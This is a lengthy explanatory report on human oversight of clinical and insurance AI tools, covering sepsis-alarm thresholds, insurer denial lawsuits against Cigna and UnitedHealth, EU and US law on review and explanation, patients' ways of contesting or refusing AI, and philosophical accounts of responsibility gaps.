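To compare the four health systems fairly, Wong and colleagues calculated the alarm threshold each would need, on a score from 0 to 100, to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

| Health system | Threshold needed | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alarms per case starting within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 88% | 26% | 26 |
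| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 96% | 20% | 21 |

Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have had many more alarms to deal with at Michigan's threshold of 14. All these hospitals had already adjusted the model to their own patients, so the differences may be larger among hospitals that install it without adjusting it.

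The model did better where most sepsis began in the emergency department and worse in the two hospital systems made up only of large specialist centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated conditions. A hospital could therefore need different thresholds for different wards.

The last column counts repeated alarms for the same patient, because the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. This can make a good model look very poor. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the second version, found that 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but roughly 24 alerts were false for every true one. The patient figure is more useful for deciding whom to put on a watch list, and the alert figure for estimating how often a nurse's phone will ring. A hospital can silence repeats for eight hours after each alarm,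 which Wong and colleagues found would substantially reduce the total, but this does not make the remaining alarms more accurate.

### Staffing and recording the review

Suppose a hospital's tool raises 100 alarms a day and a nurse needs five minutes to check each one. The checks would take more than eight hours of nursing time a day. At 22 alarms per case, nurses would spend nearly two hours checking alarms for each case caught. That may well be worthwhile for a deadly disease, particularly if the alarm comes hours before a doctor would have noticed. But if the hospital installs the tool without adding staff, nurses will either neglect other patients or clear the alarms without looking.

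Davy van de Sande and colleagues, as summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, say that effective human review requires four things of the reviewer: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. A clinician can acquire some of the knowledge herself, but the other three depend almost wholly on her employer. Medical Protection's example of the missed tumour does not mention how many other X-rays were waiting for Dr A, which would affect the time available for review.

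The hospital also needs a record of what reviewers do. When a clinician overrides the tool by rejecting its output, a useful log includes her reason and what later happened to the patient. Without the outcomes, a manager could misread the acceptance rate and reward the wrong department. A 98% acceptance rate may mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it, and a 50% rate may mean that the tool is poor or that staff stopped trusting it after a bad first month.

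### Noticing decline, reporting incidents and switching off

A tool can get worse without any change to its code when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients. Hospitals can guard against this by repeating the local test every year, but the test is harder to do well once clinicians are acting on the tool's outputs.

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if there were signs of organ failure and a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to place those orders, the patient meets the definition partly because of the alarm, and the tool looks more accurate than it is. But if a correct alarm leads to treatment early enough to prevent organ failure, the patient never meets the definition and the alarm counts as false. The researchers found that the overall rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version arrived, which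 makes a large distortion less likely. A hospital that looks only at its monthly accuracy figure would not know to check for such distortions.

Incident reports fail when they leave out the AI's role. If a hospital discovers that a radiologist missed a tumour, it will probably record her error but may not record what the software had displayed. The developer and the other hospitals that use the product then never hear about the case. Adding a compulsory question about AI to the reporting form would be an easy improvement, but it would help only if clinicians knew that a tool had been involved.

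Finally, somebody must be able to turn the tool off, and the hospital must be able to manage without it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the four health systems depended on the alarms for patient care and could not suspend them. Stopping is even harder for a hospital that has cut its second readers, or whose newer doctors have never worked without the software. It may keep a tool it knows is failing because the alternative is worse. Hospitals have to plan for this before they buy the tool, while the old way of working still exists.

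Hospitals already take similar steps for drugs and infusion pumps. With AI, a hospital can skip unusually many of these steps without anyone noticing, as long as a clinician's name is on each decision.

### Insurers' reviews

A careless review eventually harms a hospital, if only through a lawsuit, but an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay saves money unless the patient objects. Insurers' reviews are therefore a hard test of whether requiring a human decision protects patients.

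Cigna used a system called PxDx, which compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis and flags claims where the two do not match. A doctor employed by Cigna then signs the denials. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the complaint against Cigna alleges doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second. Cigna has called PxDx a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment, and says nobody goes without care because it reviews these claims after treatment. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California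 to let them represent three million members.

Whether PxDx counts as AI hardly matters here. If the reported times are right, a licensed doctor approved every denial but could not have read the patients' records. Doctors may have opened a few difficult cases and approved the rest in bulk, but then the bulk approvals took even less time than the reported average.

The case against UnitedHealth is more difficult. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older Americans. A tool called nH Predict compares a patient with past patients to estimate, among other things, how long she will need to stay in a nursing facility. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, had about 19 days of rehabilitation covered before payments stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further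 care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023, which claims that the company used the tool in place of doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* reports the plaintiffs' claim of a "90% error rate". That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Very few patients appeal, so it is not the tool's error rate.

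UnitedHealth answers that only doctors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) can approve a stay but cannot refuse one. A coordinator who is unsure whether a stay is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 doctors. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set the dates for reviewing the stay.

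This design is sensible because it puts a doctor at the point where a mistake would hurt the patient. But even if the company's account is entirely true, the tool could still influence who loses coverage. Suppose nH Predict estimates a 17-day stay for a woman with a broken hip. Her coordinator schedules a review for about then and, because she is walking a little, refers the case to a doctor, who never sees the estimate. If the tool had estimated 30 days, she might not have been reviewed until she was well enough to go home.

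Pressure on the coordinators would strengthen this influence. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, it left more room for individual patients, though shorter stays would have to offset any longer ones.

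HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. NaviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% where insurers decided for themselves, and the insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that patients appealed. Critics often use these figures against nH Predict, but UnitedHealth says that its coordinators had stopped using the algorithm for admission requests in May 2023, and that its doctors never relied on it to refuse them. If so, the algorithm cannot explain these refusals, and the human review meant to protect patients failed. Doctors made the refusals, and nearly all of those challenged turned out to be wrong or at least not worth defending.

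The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided what role nH Predict played. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims go ahead because the company had promised members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's goals, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, coordinators' incentives, and oversight by the company's AI Review Board. The company does not have to disclose the source code. In August it asked to add a defence based on rates filed with regulators, in its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026). The court allowed this on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to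 its *Minute Entry* (2026).

Records of individual decisions would be the most informative evidence. If patients with similar injuries and progress lost coverage on different days, and those days tracked the tool's estimates, then the estimates affected the decisions, regardless of what the doctors saw on their screens.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool used in the review must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and must not rely solely on data about groups. The rule on AI tools is the more valuable one, because a doctor who signs a denial every second or two still meets a requirement that a doctor decide, and the law sets no minimum time for reading a file. The law probably would not have helped Lokken even if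 he had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

### Whether the human in the loop is a symbol

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint published in *The Lancet* in June, argue that human review of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. They give three reasons:

- AI can amplify existing inequalities on a scale that no previous tool could.
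- A single reviewer, whom policies treat as neutral, does not detect harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.
- Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly.

The third reason has the most evidence, including the insurers' reviews and the experiments in which clinicians followed wrong outputs. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that in many poorer countries one clinician cares for so many patients that requiring constant human review is unrealistic and may even increase the risk.

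The second reason is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a sepsis model has these sensitivities, and each group has the same number of patients with sepsis:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 70% | 90% |
| White patients | 90% | 70% |

The model's sensitivity is 80% for women, for men, for Black patients and for white patients, so an audit that examines sex and race separately finds nothing wrong. Yet the model misses three times as many Black women as Black men. A ward nurse would not notice, since she sees perhaps a few septic patients a month. Wong and colleagues checked the Epic model separately for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major ones. That is reassuring, but their check would not have revealed a pattern like this.

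The first two reasons are good arguments for statistical audits by the institution. They show that reviews of individual cases cannot find this kind of harm, but not that such reviews are useless. The word "symbolic" describes the reviews by Cigna's doctors, if the reports are accurate, much better than those by the Swedish radiologists in the MASAI trial, who found more cancers with AI support.

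Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one voice in clinical deliberation, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The power to suspend is the most original of these proposals. It would give patients a say in switching systems off, the step hospitals find hardest, but communities would need the hospital's data to use this power well.

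Ben Green made a related argument about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies assign to them. Worse, in his view, the policies legitimise flawed tools. By promising that an official will have the final word, an agency can adopt a dubious algorithm that it could never have defended letting decide alone. If the algorithm then does harm, the official takes the blame. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

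Green's criticism is more specific than the Viewpoint's, and a hospital can apply it as a test by asking whether it would buy a tool if nobody were going to review the outputs. If it would not, the case for buying the tool depends on the review, and the hospital should have evidence that the review works in its own wards. The 44% of hospitals that tested for bias in 2023 could at least have begun to answer the question. Abulibdeh and colleagues are more concerned with who holds power after the tool is in use, whereas Green wants to stop some tools from being adopted.

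Promising human review can also expose an institution to legal claims. Lokken's estate still has a case because UnitedHealth told its members that clinicians would decide. If the company had said that software would set the length of each stay, the contract claim would have been far weaker.

### The case for keeping human review

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that the experiments in which AI did better alone than with a clinician do not reflect the whole of clinical practice. They are therefore weaker evidence against human review as a whole than they may seem.

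The best reason to keep reviewers is that they have information the software lacks. A nurse, for example, can see that a patient with a low sepsis score looks grey and confused. This advantage will shrink as tools take in more of the patient's record, but much of what matters in a consultation is never recorded.

Reviewers also protect against failures that nobody thought to test for. A validation study covers only patients, scanners and software versions that existed at the time. If a later update goes wrong, a radiologist may notice within a day that the marks are in strange places, while the next annual audit could be months away. Noticing such a gross failure is much easier than catching one subtle error among thousands of correct outputs.

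An institution evaluates an AI tool by comparing it with independent human judgements. If every radiologist reads with the software switched on, the hospital gradually loses the ability to tell whether the software still helps. It could keep that ability with little extra work by having radiologists read a random sample of scans without the software.

This supports putting people where they have information or can notice a failure, and giving them time to review cases, but it doesn't require a person to approve every output. A hospital that supervised AI this way might catch more errors while reviewing fewer cases than it does now.

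### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with human review in two articles, which apply to "high-risk" systems. Many medical devices that contain AI fall into this class because an outside body must assess them before sale. The class also includes systems that triage emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care. Private health insurers' tools count as high-risk if they assess risk or set prices. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention reviewing claims, so a tool like nH Predict might not count if a private insurer used it.

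Article 14 binds developers. They must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand its capacities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse an output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the automatic logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months.

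The two articles cover most of the steps at which hospitals fail, and they treat oversight as something an institution has to provide. But of van de Sande's four conditions, hospitals are most likely to leave out time, and neither article mentions it. A regulator could interpret "support", or Article 14's requirement that people be able to oversee the system effectively, as including time. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since trained physicians have followed flawed advice in experiments. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short too. The man with the cough had his second X-ray six months after the first, so a hospital that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the software's output just when someone had a reason to look for it.

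These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported that the EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, which set human oversight duties for developers and hospitals respectively, may never apply to medical devices in their current form. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would also move medical devices into a group of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. If the Parliament and the member states adopt it, neither article would apply to an X-ray reader that is high-risk only because it is a device. The Commission could restore Article 14's design requirements through rules made under device law,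 as the Act already provides for cars and aircraft. Article 26 would be harder to replace, because device law mainly regulates manufacturers. A developer might therefore have to build an override into the software without any European rule on AI requiring the hospital to give anyone the training and authority to use that override.

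## How patients can contest an AI-assisted decision

However well a hospital supervises its tools, some outputs will be wrong, and the patient may be the first to suspect it. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge an output, or a decision based on it, and to have it reconsidered. A patient may have to take five steps:

- find out that someone used an AI tool
- get reasons for the decision
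- correct any wrong data
- obtain a fresh human judgement
- complain or appeal if the decision still stands.

If nobody told the man with the cough that software had screened his X-ray, he could not have taken even the first step. Kathryn, the patient with the high opioid scores, found out about her scores and worked out the probable reason for them, but nobody would reconsider.

### What a patient would need to know

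The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) argue that a right to disagree is empty without the information a patient needs to disagree effectively. They list thirteen items of this kind under four headings. The last column gives questions the man with the cough might have asked.

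| What a patient may contest | What the patient must be able to learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Which personal data the tool used, and their sources | Did the software know about my cough? |
| Bias | What data the developer trained it on, who labelled them, and any tests for bias | Did anyone test it on people like me? |
| Performance | How accurate it is and how testers measured this; the key inputs, the alternative diagnoses and what would reopen the question | How often does it miss a tumour near the hilum? |
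| Division of labour | What the tool did, what the professionals did, and who is responsible | Did the radiologist see the output before looking? |

Ploug and Holm think doctors must tell every patient that they used AI advice, but need to explain the rest only if the patient asks. They expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. Developers and hospitals must still have the other answers ready, and hospitals must train staff to explain them.

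They also argue that contestability does not require a less accurate tool, because nobody has to follow the whole calculation. This is mostly right, but the list of key inputs is the difficult item, because explanations of opaque models can be inaccurate.

Accuracy figures alone give a patient weak grounds for a challenge, because someone who learns that a tool misses 40% of tumours still does not know whether it missed theirs. Ploug and Holm therefore add the alternatives and the conditions for reconsidering the decision. The most useful thing to tell the man with the cough would have been that a clear X-ray does not rule out cancer and that he should come back if the cough lasted another three weeks, which a GP could have done without knowing anything about the software.

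Ploug and Holm argue that patients should be able to contest human diagnoses too, since doctors can also be biased and cannot fully reconstruct their own reasoning. They suggest that people may need more information in areas such as lending or the courts, where interests conflict, than in health care, where decisions must serve the patient. By that reasoning, a patient whose insurer refuses to pay should be entitled to more than the thirteen items.

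### Finding out that AI was used

*Cautious optimism* questioned 20 people in the UK in late 2024, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. All of them thought it very important to know when they were dealing with an AI system or its decisions. The sample was too small and too deliberately varied to show how common this view is, and other studies have found dissent. In *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, a study about stroke care, one patient pointed out that nobody asks patients whether a doctor may use a computer. Health professionals in *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* saw no need for consent if the clinician makes the decision and AI only helps.

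Telling patients about all the software a hospital uses would probably teach them to ignore the notices. The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* treats full disclosure as unsettled, but notes a common concern that hospitals do not tell patients about tools that sort them by risk or plan their discharge. A workable rule would be to disclose any tool whose output could change what happens to the patient, such as a discharge planning tool but not a spell checker.

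American laws differ on when patients must be told about the use of AI. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic or hospital uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. No notice is required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption makes sense if reviewers reliably catch errors, but the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that they do. The law also does not cover tools that mark X-rays or calculate risk scores.

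Since September 2025, a Texas law, SB 1188, has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, even if they review the output. The man with the cough would therefore have been more likely to learn about the software in Texas than in California. Neither law entitles a patient to a new assessment.

Hospitals have some reason to worry that disclosing the use of AI could lead some patients to reject good advice. Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed 2,280 people medical advice and varied only its supposed source. Participants rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed that AI had produced it, alone or with a doctor, and they were less willing to follow it. But hiding the tool would take away patients' chance to object when the advice is bad. The participants were judging advice in an online experiment, not their own care, and the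 researchers did not test whether informed patients notice more errors. A trial that tested this would be more useful to hospitals than another measurement of trust.

### European rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. The conditions are stricter for health data. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

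The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes much of medicine, because a clinician usually approves the output. A hospital might therefore escape a duty to the patient by adding a reviewer who hardly looks at the output. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with 2018 guidelines that require more than a token review, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Cigna's doctors would probably fail that test if the reported times are right, but Dr A would probably pass it. Britain has since replaced Article 22 with its own rules, which depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

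The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

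An opioid risk score closely resembles this case. If a company supplied such scores in Europe and pharmacies routinely turned away people with high scores, the company would struggle to argue that it had made no decision. The ruling is less helpful to a patient whose radiologist has looked at the same image as the software. The Court did not consider hospitals, and a judge would need evidence of how often clinicians depart from the tool's output.

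A second ruling, on the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, came in February 2025. The case began when a woman could not get a mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had found her financially unreliable. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, stresses that the Court recognised a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. It may meet this requirement by telling her how different data would have changed the result, but not by giving her only a complex formula. If it claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

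An explanation of this kind could have helped Kathryn. If someone had told her that her score would have been much lower without certain prescriptions, she could have pointed out that they were for her pets. But the ruling interprets a right that applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a European patient would first have to show that the decision met that condition.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the EU's AI Act lets patients ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions that a deployer, such as a hospital, takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a human reviewer was involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the patient must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

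Article 86 applies only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency triage, so a patient could ask for an explanation if a triage tool had sent them to the back of the queue. It does not cover most diagnostic devices. If an X-ray reader is high-risk only because it is a medical device, a patient whose tumour it missed could not ask for an explanation under Article 86. The article also applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the GDPR's right to an explanation comes first.

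The date from which Article 86 applies is less clear. A consumer manual from the Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. Since then, the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may have taken effect on the original date. However, a hospital could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Patients cannot rely on the right until a court or the European Commission settles the point.

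BEUC wants official guidelines to make the right easier to use. Deployers would explain significant decisions without being asked, and would have to give prompt reasons for any refusal. A person who suspected from the explanation that the deployer had broken the Act could then complain to the authority that enforces it.

### Correcting the data

The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. American patients can ask a doctor or hospital to amend their records, but the provider may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. The patient can then add a statement of disagreement. A doctor may read that statement, but it probably won't affect a risk score built on diagnosis codes and prescriptions. Correction also doesn't help patients like Kathryn, whose data may be accurate.

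Patients could correct some errors more easily before the software produces an output. *Cautious optimism* used the example of DAISY, a triage system under study at Scarborough Hospital in England. Patients enter their medical history and symptoms on a tablet, and connected devices measure signs such as blood pressure. The software suggests possible conditions and tests, and a clinician approves, changes or rejects them. One participant suggested adding a summary page where patients could check their answers. The page would cost little and would help participants who feared that such a system would misunderstand their accent. It might also reassure a participant who can unlock his identical twin's phone with his face and worried that a system would open the wrong twin's records.

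Focus-group participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to dispute or correct the recommendation as well as the data. Some patients would find this hard even with an interface designed for it. One person in *Cautious optimism* thought it was more difficult to "assert [my] case with a robot than with a human", and several said that doctors had already disbelieved them because of their age or sex. Patients who expect to be disbelieved may not speak up, even if they have the right to contest a decision.

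### A second opinion

In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), Ploug and Holm propose that patients diagnosed with the help of AI should have a right to an independent second opinion, which the health system should arrange. They add that another independent AI system might provide it instead of a doctor. A doctor's second opinion takes time to arrange, so patients can currently get one only for non-urgent treatment. Software could give one in an emergency, when clinicians are under time pressure and more likely to follow the first tool uncritically.

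The proposal depends on how independent the second system is from the first. Suppose one tool has missed ten tumours, and another normally finds 70% of tumours. If their errors are unrelated, the second should find about seven of the ten. If both developers trained on similar images and both tools miss faint shadows, the second might find only one or two. A hospital could check for shared errors by running both tools on the same X-rays, as Maiter's team did with seven tools, and counting how many tumours both missed.

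A second X-ray reader would work from the same image as the first, so its output would not reflect a persistent cough. A human reviewer could consider the cough, but only if the hospital gave her the patient's account and enough time.

### Refusing AI altogether

Ploug and Holm have also argued that patients should be able to insist that physicians alone make the diagnosis and the treatment plan. They do not mean that a hospital must remove all equipment containing AI. Their main justification is political. A patient should be free to act on concerns about what AI will do to society, provided that the concerns are rational and the patient could defend them to fellow citizens.

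De Miguel Beriain (2020), in *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning*, supports the right but rejects a justification that depends on rational interests, because somebody would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. He bases the right on autonomy and social pluralism instead. In his view, it should give way in at least three situations: when it conflicts with a physician's duty not to cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment, when it costs too much, and when it deprives other patients of adequate care.

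The Swedish mammography trial gives an idea of how much extra work refusals would create. AI support reduced the readings per woman from two to about 1.1, so each woman who refused AI would need nearly one extra reading. In a programme with 10,000 women, 1% refusing would add about 90 readings, which a hospital could easily handle, but 20% refusing would add nearly 1,800. Other women might then wait longer for their results.

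These women might also get worse care, since screening without AI found fewer cancers in the trial. That difference is worth explaining to a woman who wants to refuse AI, but it hardly justifies overruling her, because she can decline screening altogether. De Miguel Beriain's first limit is more convincing when a patient asks a doctor to do something the doctor considers harmful.

Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish two requests that patients may make about large language models (LLMs). A patient who asks her doctor not to send her records to an outside company is asking to be left alone, and has a strong claim. A request that the hospital maintain a whole alternative service is harder to justify because it requires staff and money. They add that refusal can be a rational response to uncertainty if developers have not tested a model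 on people like the patient. They advise doctors to ask what exactly worries the patient, explain which uses of LLMs they can avoid, and record the agreement.

Even a firm legal right would be of little use without an alternative to AI. One respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* asked what would happen once humans had lost the skill of reading scans or were unavailable to read them. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that patients in Britain may refuse treatment for any reason, but that it is less clear whether they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue. Professionals have traditionally decided how to process a sample.

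A right to refuse can also burden sick people. Someone waiting for a cancer diagnosis can't reasonably be expected to assess a validation study, and a hospital might later argue that the patient accepted the risk. A participant in the PEG-AI survey worried that consent would shift responsibility onto patients in this way. Ploug and Holm themselves consider refusal a weak protection because it leaves the faulty tool in use, denies the patient its benefits, and becomes harder to choose as those benefits grow. They prefer the second opinion for these reasons.

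### Complaints and appeals

The best figures on how often patients challenge decisions come from American insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 81.7% of those appealed. In plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, where most denials concern claims for care already given, people appealed fewer than 1% of denials.

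These figures cover all denials, whether or not the insurer used AI. A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was unreasonable, since the doctor may have sent in a missing document. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so the 80% reversal rate may not apply to denials that nobody appealed. In Medicare Advantage, about 2.8 million denials went unchallenged. If one in five of those would have been overturned on appeal, that would be about 565,000 decisions, compared with the roughly 306,000 that patients got changed.

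An appeal takes energy, and often a doctor willing to write letters. Even a successful appeal may come too late. A patient who leaves a nursing facility because payments have stopped cannot recover the lost weeks of rehabilitation by winning later, and a family that pays in the meantime, as Gene Lokken's did, needs savings. Faster appeals would help more than a longer explanation of the algorithm.

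Insurance decisions are also easier to contest, because a refusal normally comes with a letter that gives a reason and explains how to appeal. Patients get no such letter when a tool fails to flag a tumour. Participants in *Cautious optimism* were unsure how they could challenge a decision or hold anyone to account. Hospital patients probably contest AI outputs even less often than insured patients contest denials.

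Patients in the United States can also complain of discrimination. A 2024 federal rule implementing Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as AI. Since May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity but left the duties on decision tools otherwise in place.

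A patient can complain to the health department's civil rights office, but the rule does not require anyone to tell her that a tool was involved. She also knows only her own case, and discrimination usually shows up as a pattern across many patients. Ploug and Holm suggest testing individual cases by having the hospital change some of the patient's data and run the tool again. If a Black woman's risk score changes when the hospital enters "white", she has good evidence for her complaint. If the score stays the same, the tool may still disadvantage her through something that varies with race, such as her address or the number of doctors she has seen. A regulator or patients' organisation would need the records of many patients to find that out.

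## Who is morally responsible when an AI-assisted decision harms a patient

An appeal can change a decision, but it would have come too late for the man with the cough. His family may still want to know whether anyone deserves blame for his late diagnosis. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person for a harm:

- Control: the person had enough influence over what happened.
- Knowledge: the person knew enough about what they were doing and what might come of it.

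*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) adds that a lack of control or knowledge excuses people only if it is not their own fault. For example, a drunk surgeon's poor control over the knife does not excuse him.

### How everyone can fall short at once

Suppose the developer of the X-ray software tested it carefully and found no special weakness around the hilum, and the hospital bought it because its average results were good.

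| | Limits of control | Limits of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Dr A | Could write any report, but did not choose the software or its threshold | Did not know how often the software missed an abnormal hilum |
| Developer | Could retrain the software, but had no say in what a radiologist wrote | Could not tell that it would miss this tumour |
| Hospital | Could choose the tool and the threshold, but could not change how the tool read an image | Knew only the average results |

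Blame does not seem to require full control and full knowledge, because that standard would excuse everyone in this case. Dr A controlled the report, could see the prominent hilum and presumably knew about the cough from the referral, which was enough to justify suggesting a CT scan.

The other two excuses depend on how well the software was tested. A developer that never checked how its software handled the hilum is to blame for its own ignorance. In LungIMPACT, the software detected just over half of the enlarged hila that reviewers confirmed on disputed X-rays. Now that this figure is public, neither the developer of that software nor a hospital that buys it can claim to have had no warning.

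If all the excuses were good, the case would be a responsibility gap, in which someone is wronged through an AI system but no person meets the conditions for being held responsible.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004). When a machine works as its manual describes, people hold the operator responsible for the results. When it explodes or its brakes fail, they don't, because the operator lacked sufficient control. Matthias thought that learning machines put everyone in the position of the second operator. In outline, he argued:

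1. A person is morally responsible for what a machine does only if she can sufficiently predict and control it.
2. Nobody can sufficiently predict and control a machine that learns from its surroundings.
3. Nobody is therefore morally responsible for what such a machine does.

Society must then either give up these machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept the gap.

The second premise does not fit X-ray-reading software well. Such software typically learns before the hospital installs it and stays the same until the next update. Nobody can predict which tumours it will miss, but a good test shows roughly what share it will miss. The most sensitive tool in Maiter's comparison missed 16 of 72 cancers, so a hospital that installs it should expect it to miss about one in five. If responsibility requires only knowledge of that rate, there is no responsibility gap. A hospital that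 knew the rate and did nothing to protect those patients cannot claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Four kinds of gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of four gaps. It calls his the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. The missed tumour would be an example if everyone's excuse held. Large organisations produced such cases long before AI, because many people each contribute a little to the result. AI adds more people to the chain and makes the result harder to foresee. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can expect to escape blame will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

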